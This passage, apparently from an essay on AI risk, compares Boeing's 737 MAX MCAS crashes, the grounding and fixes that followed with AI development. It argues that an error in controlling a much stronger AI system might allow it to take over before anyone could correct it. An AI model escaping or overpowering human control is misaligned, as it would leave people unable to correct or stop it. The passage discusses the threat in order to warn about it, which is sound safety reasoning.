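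The largest difference is that aviation can learn from its failures. After the Ethiopian crash, regulators around the world grounded the MAX, in the United States for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and the FAA required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid. These corrections were possible because the crashes, terrible as they were, left nearly all air passengers alive and regulators and courts able to act. AI developers can learn in the same way from accidents that people can contain, but such accidents mostly involve systems that are too weak to take over. Boeing accepted that its assumption about pilots was wrong only after two crashes, and a developer with an equally wrong assumption about controlling a much stronger system might not survive the first accident.
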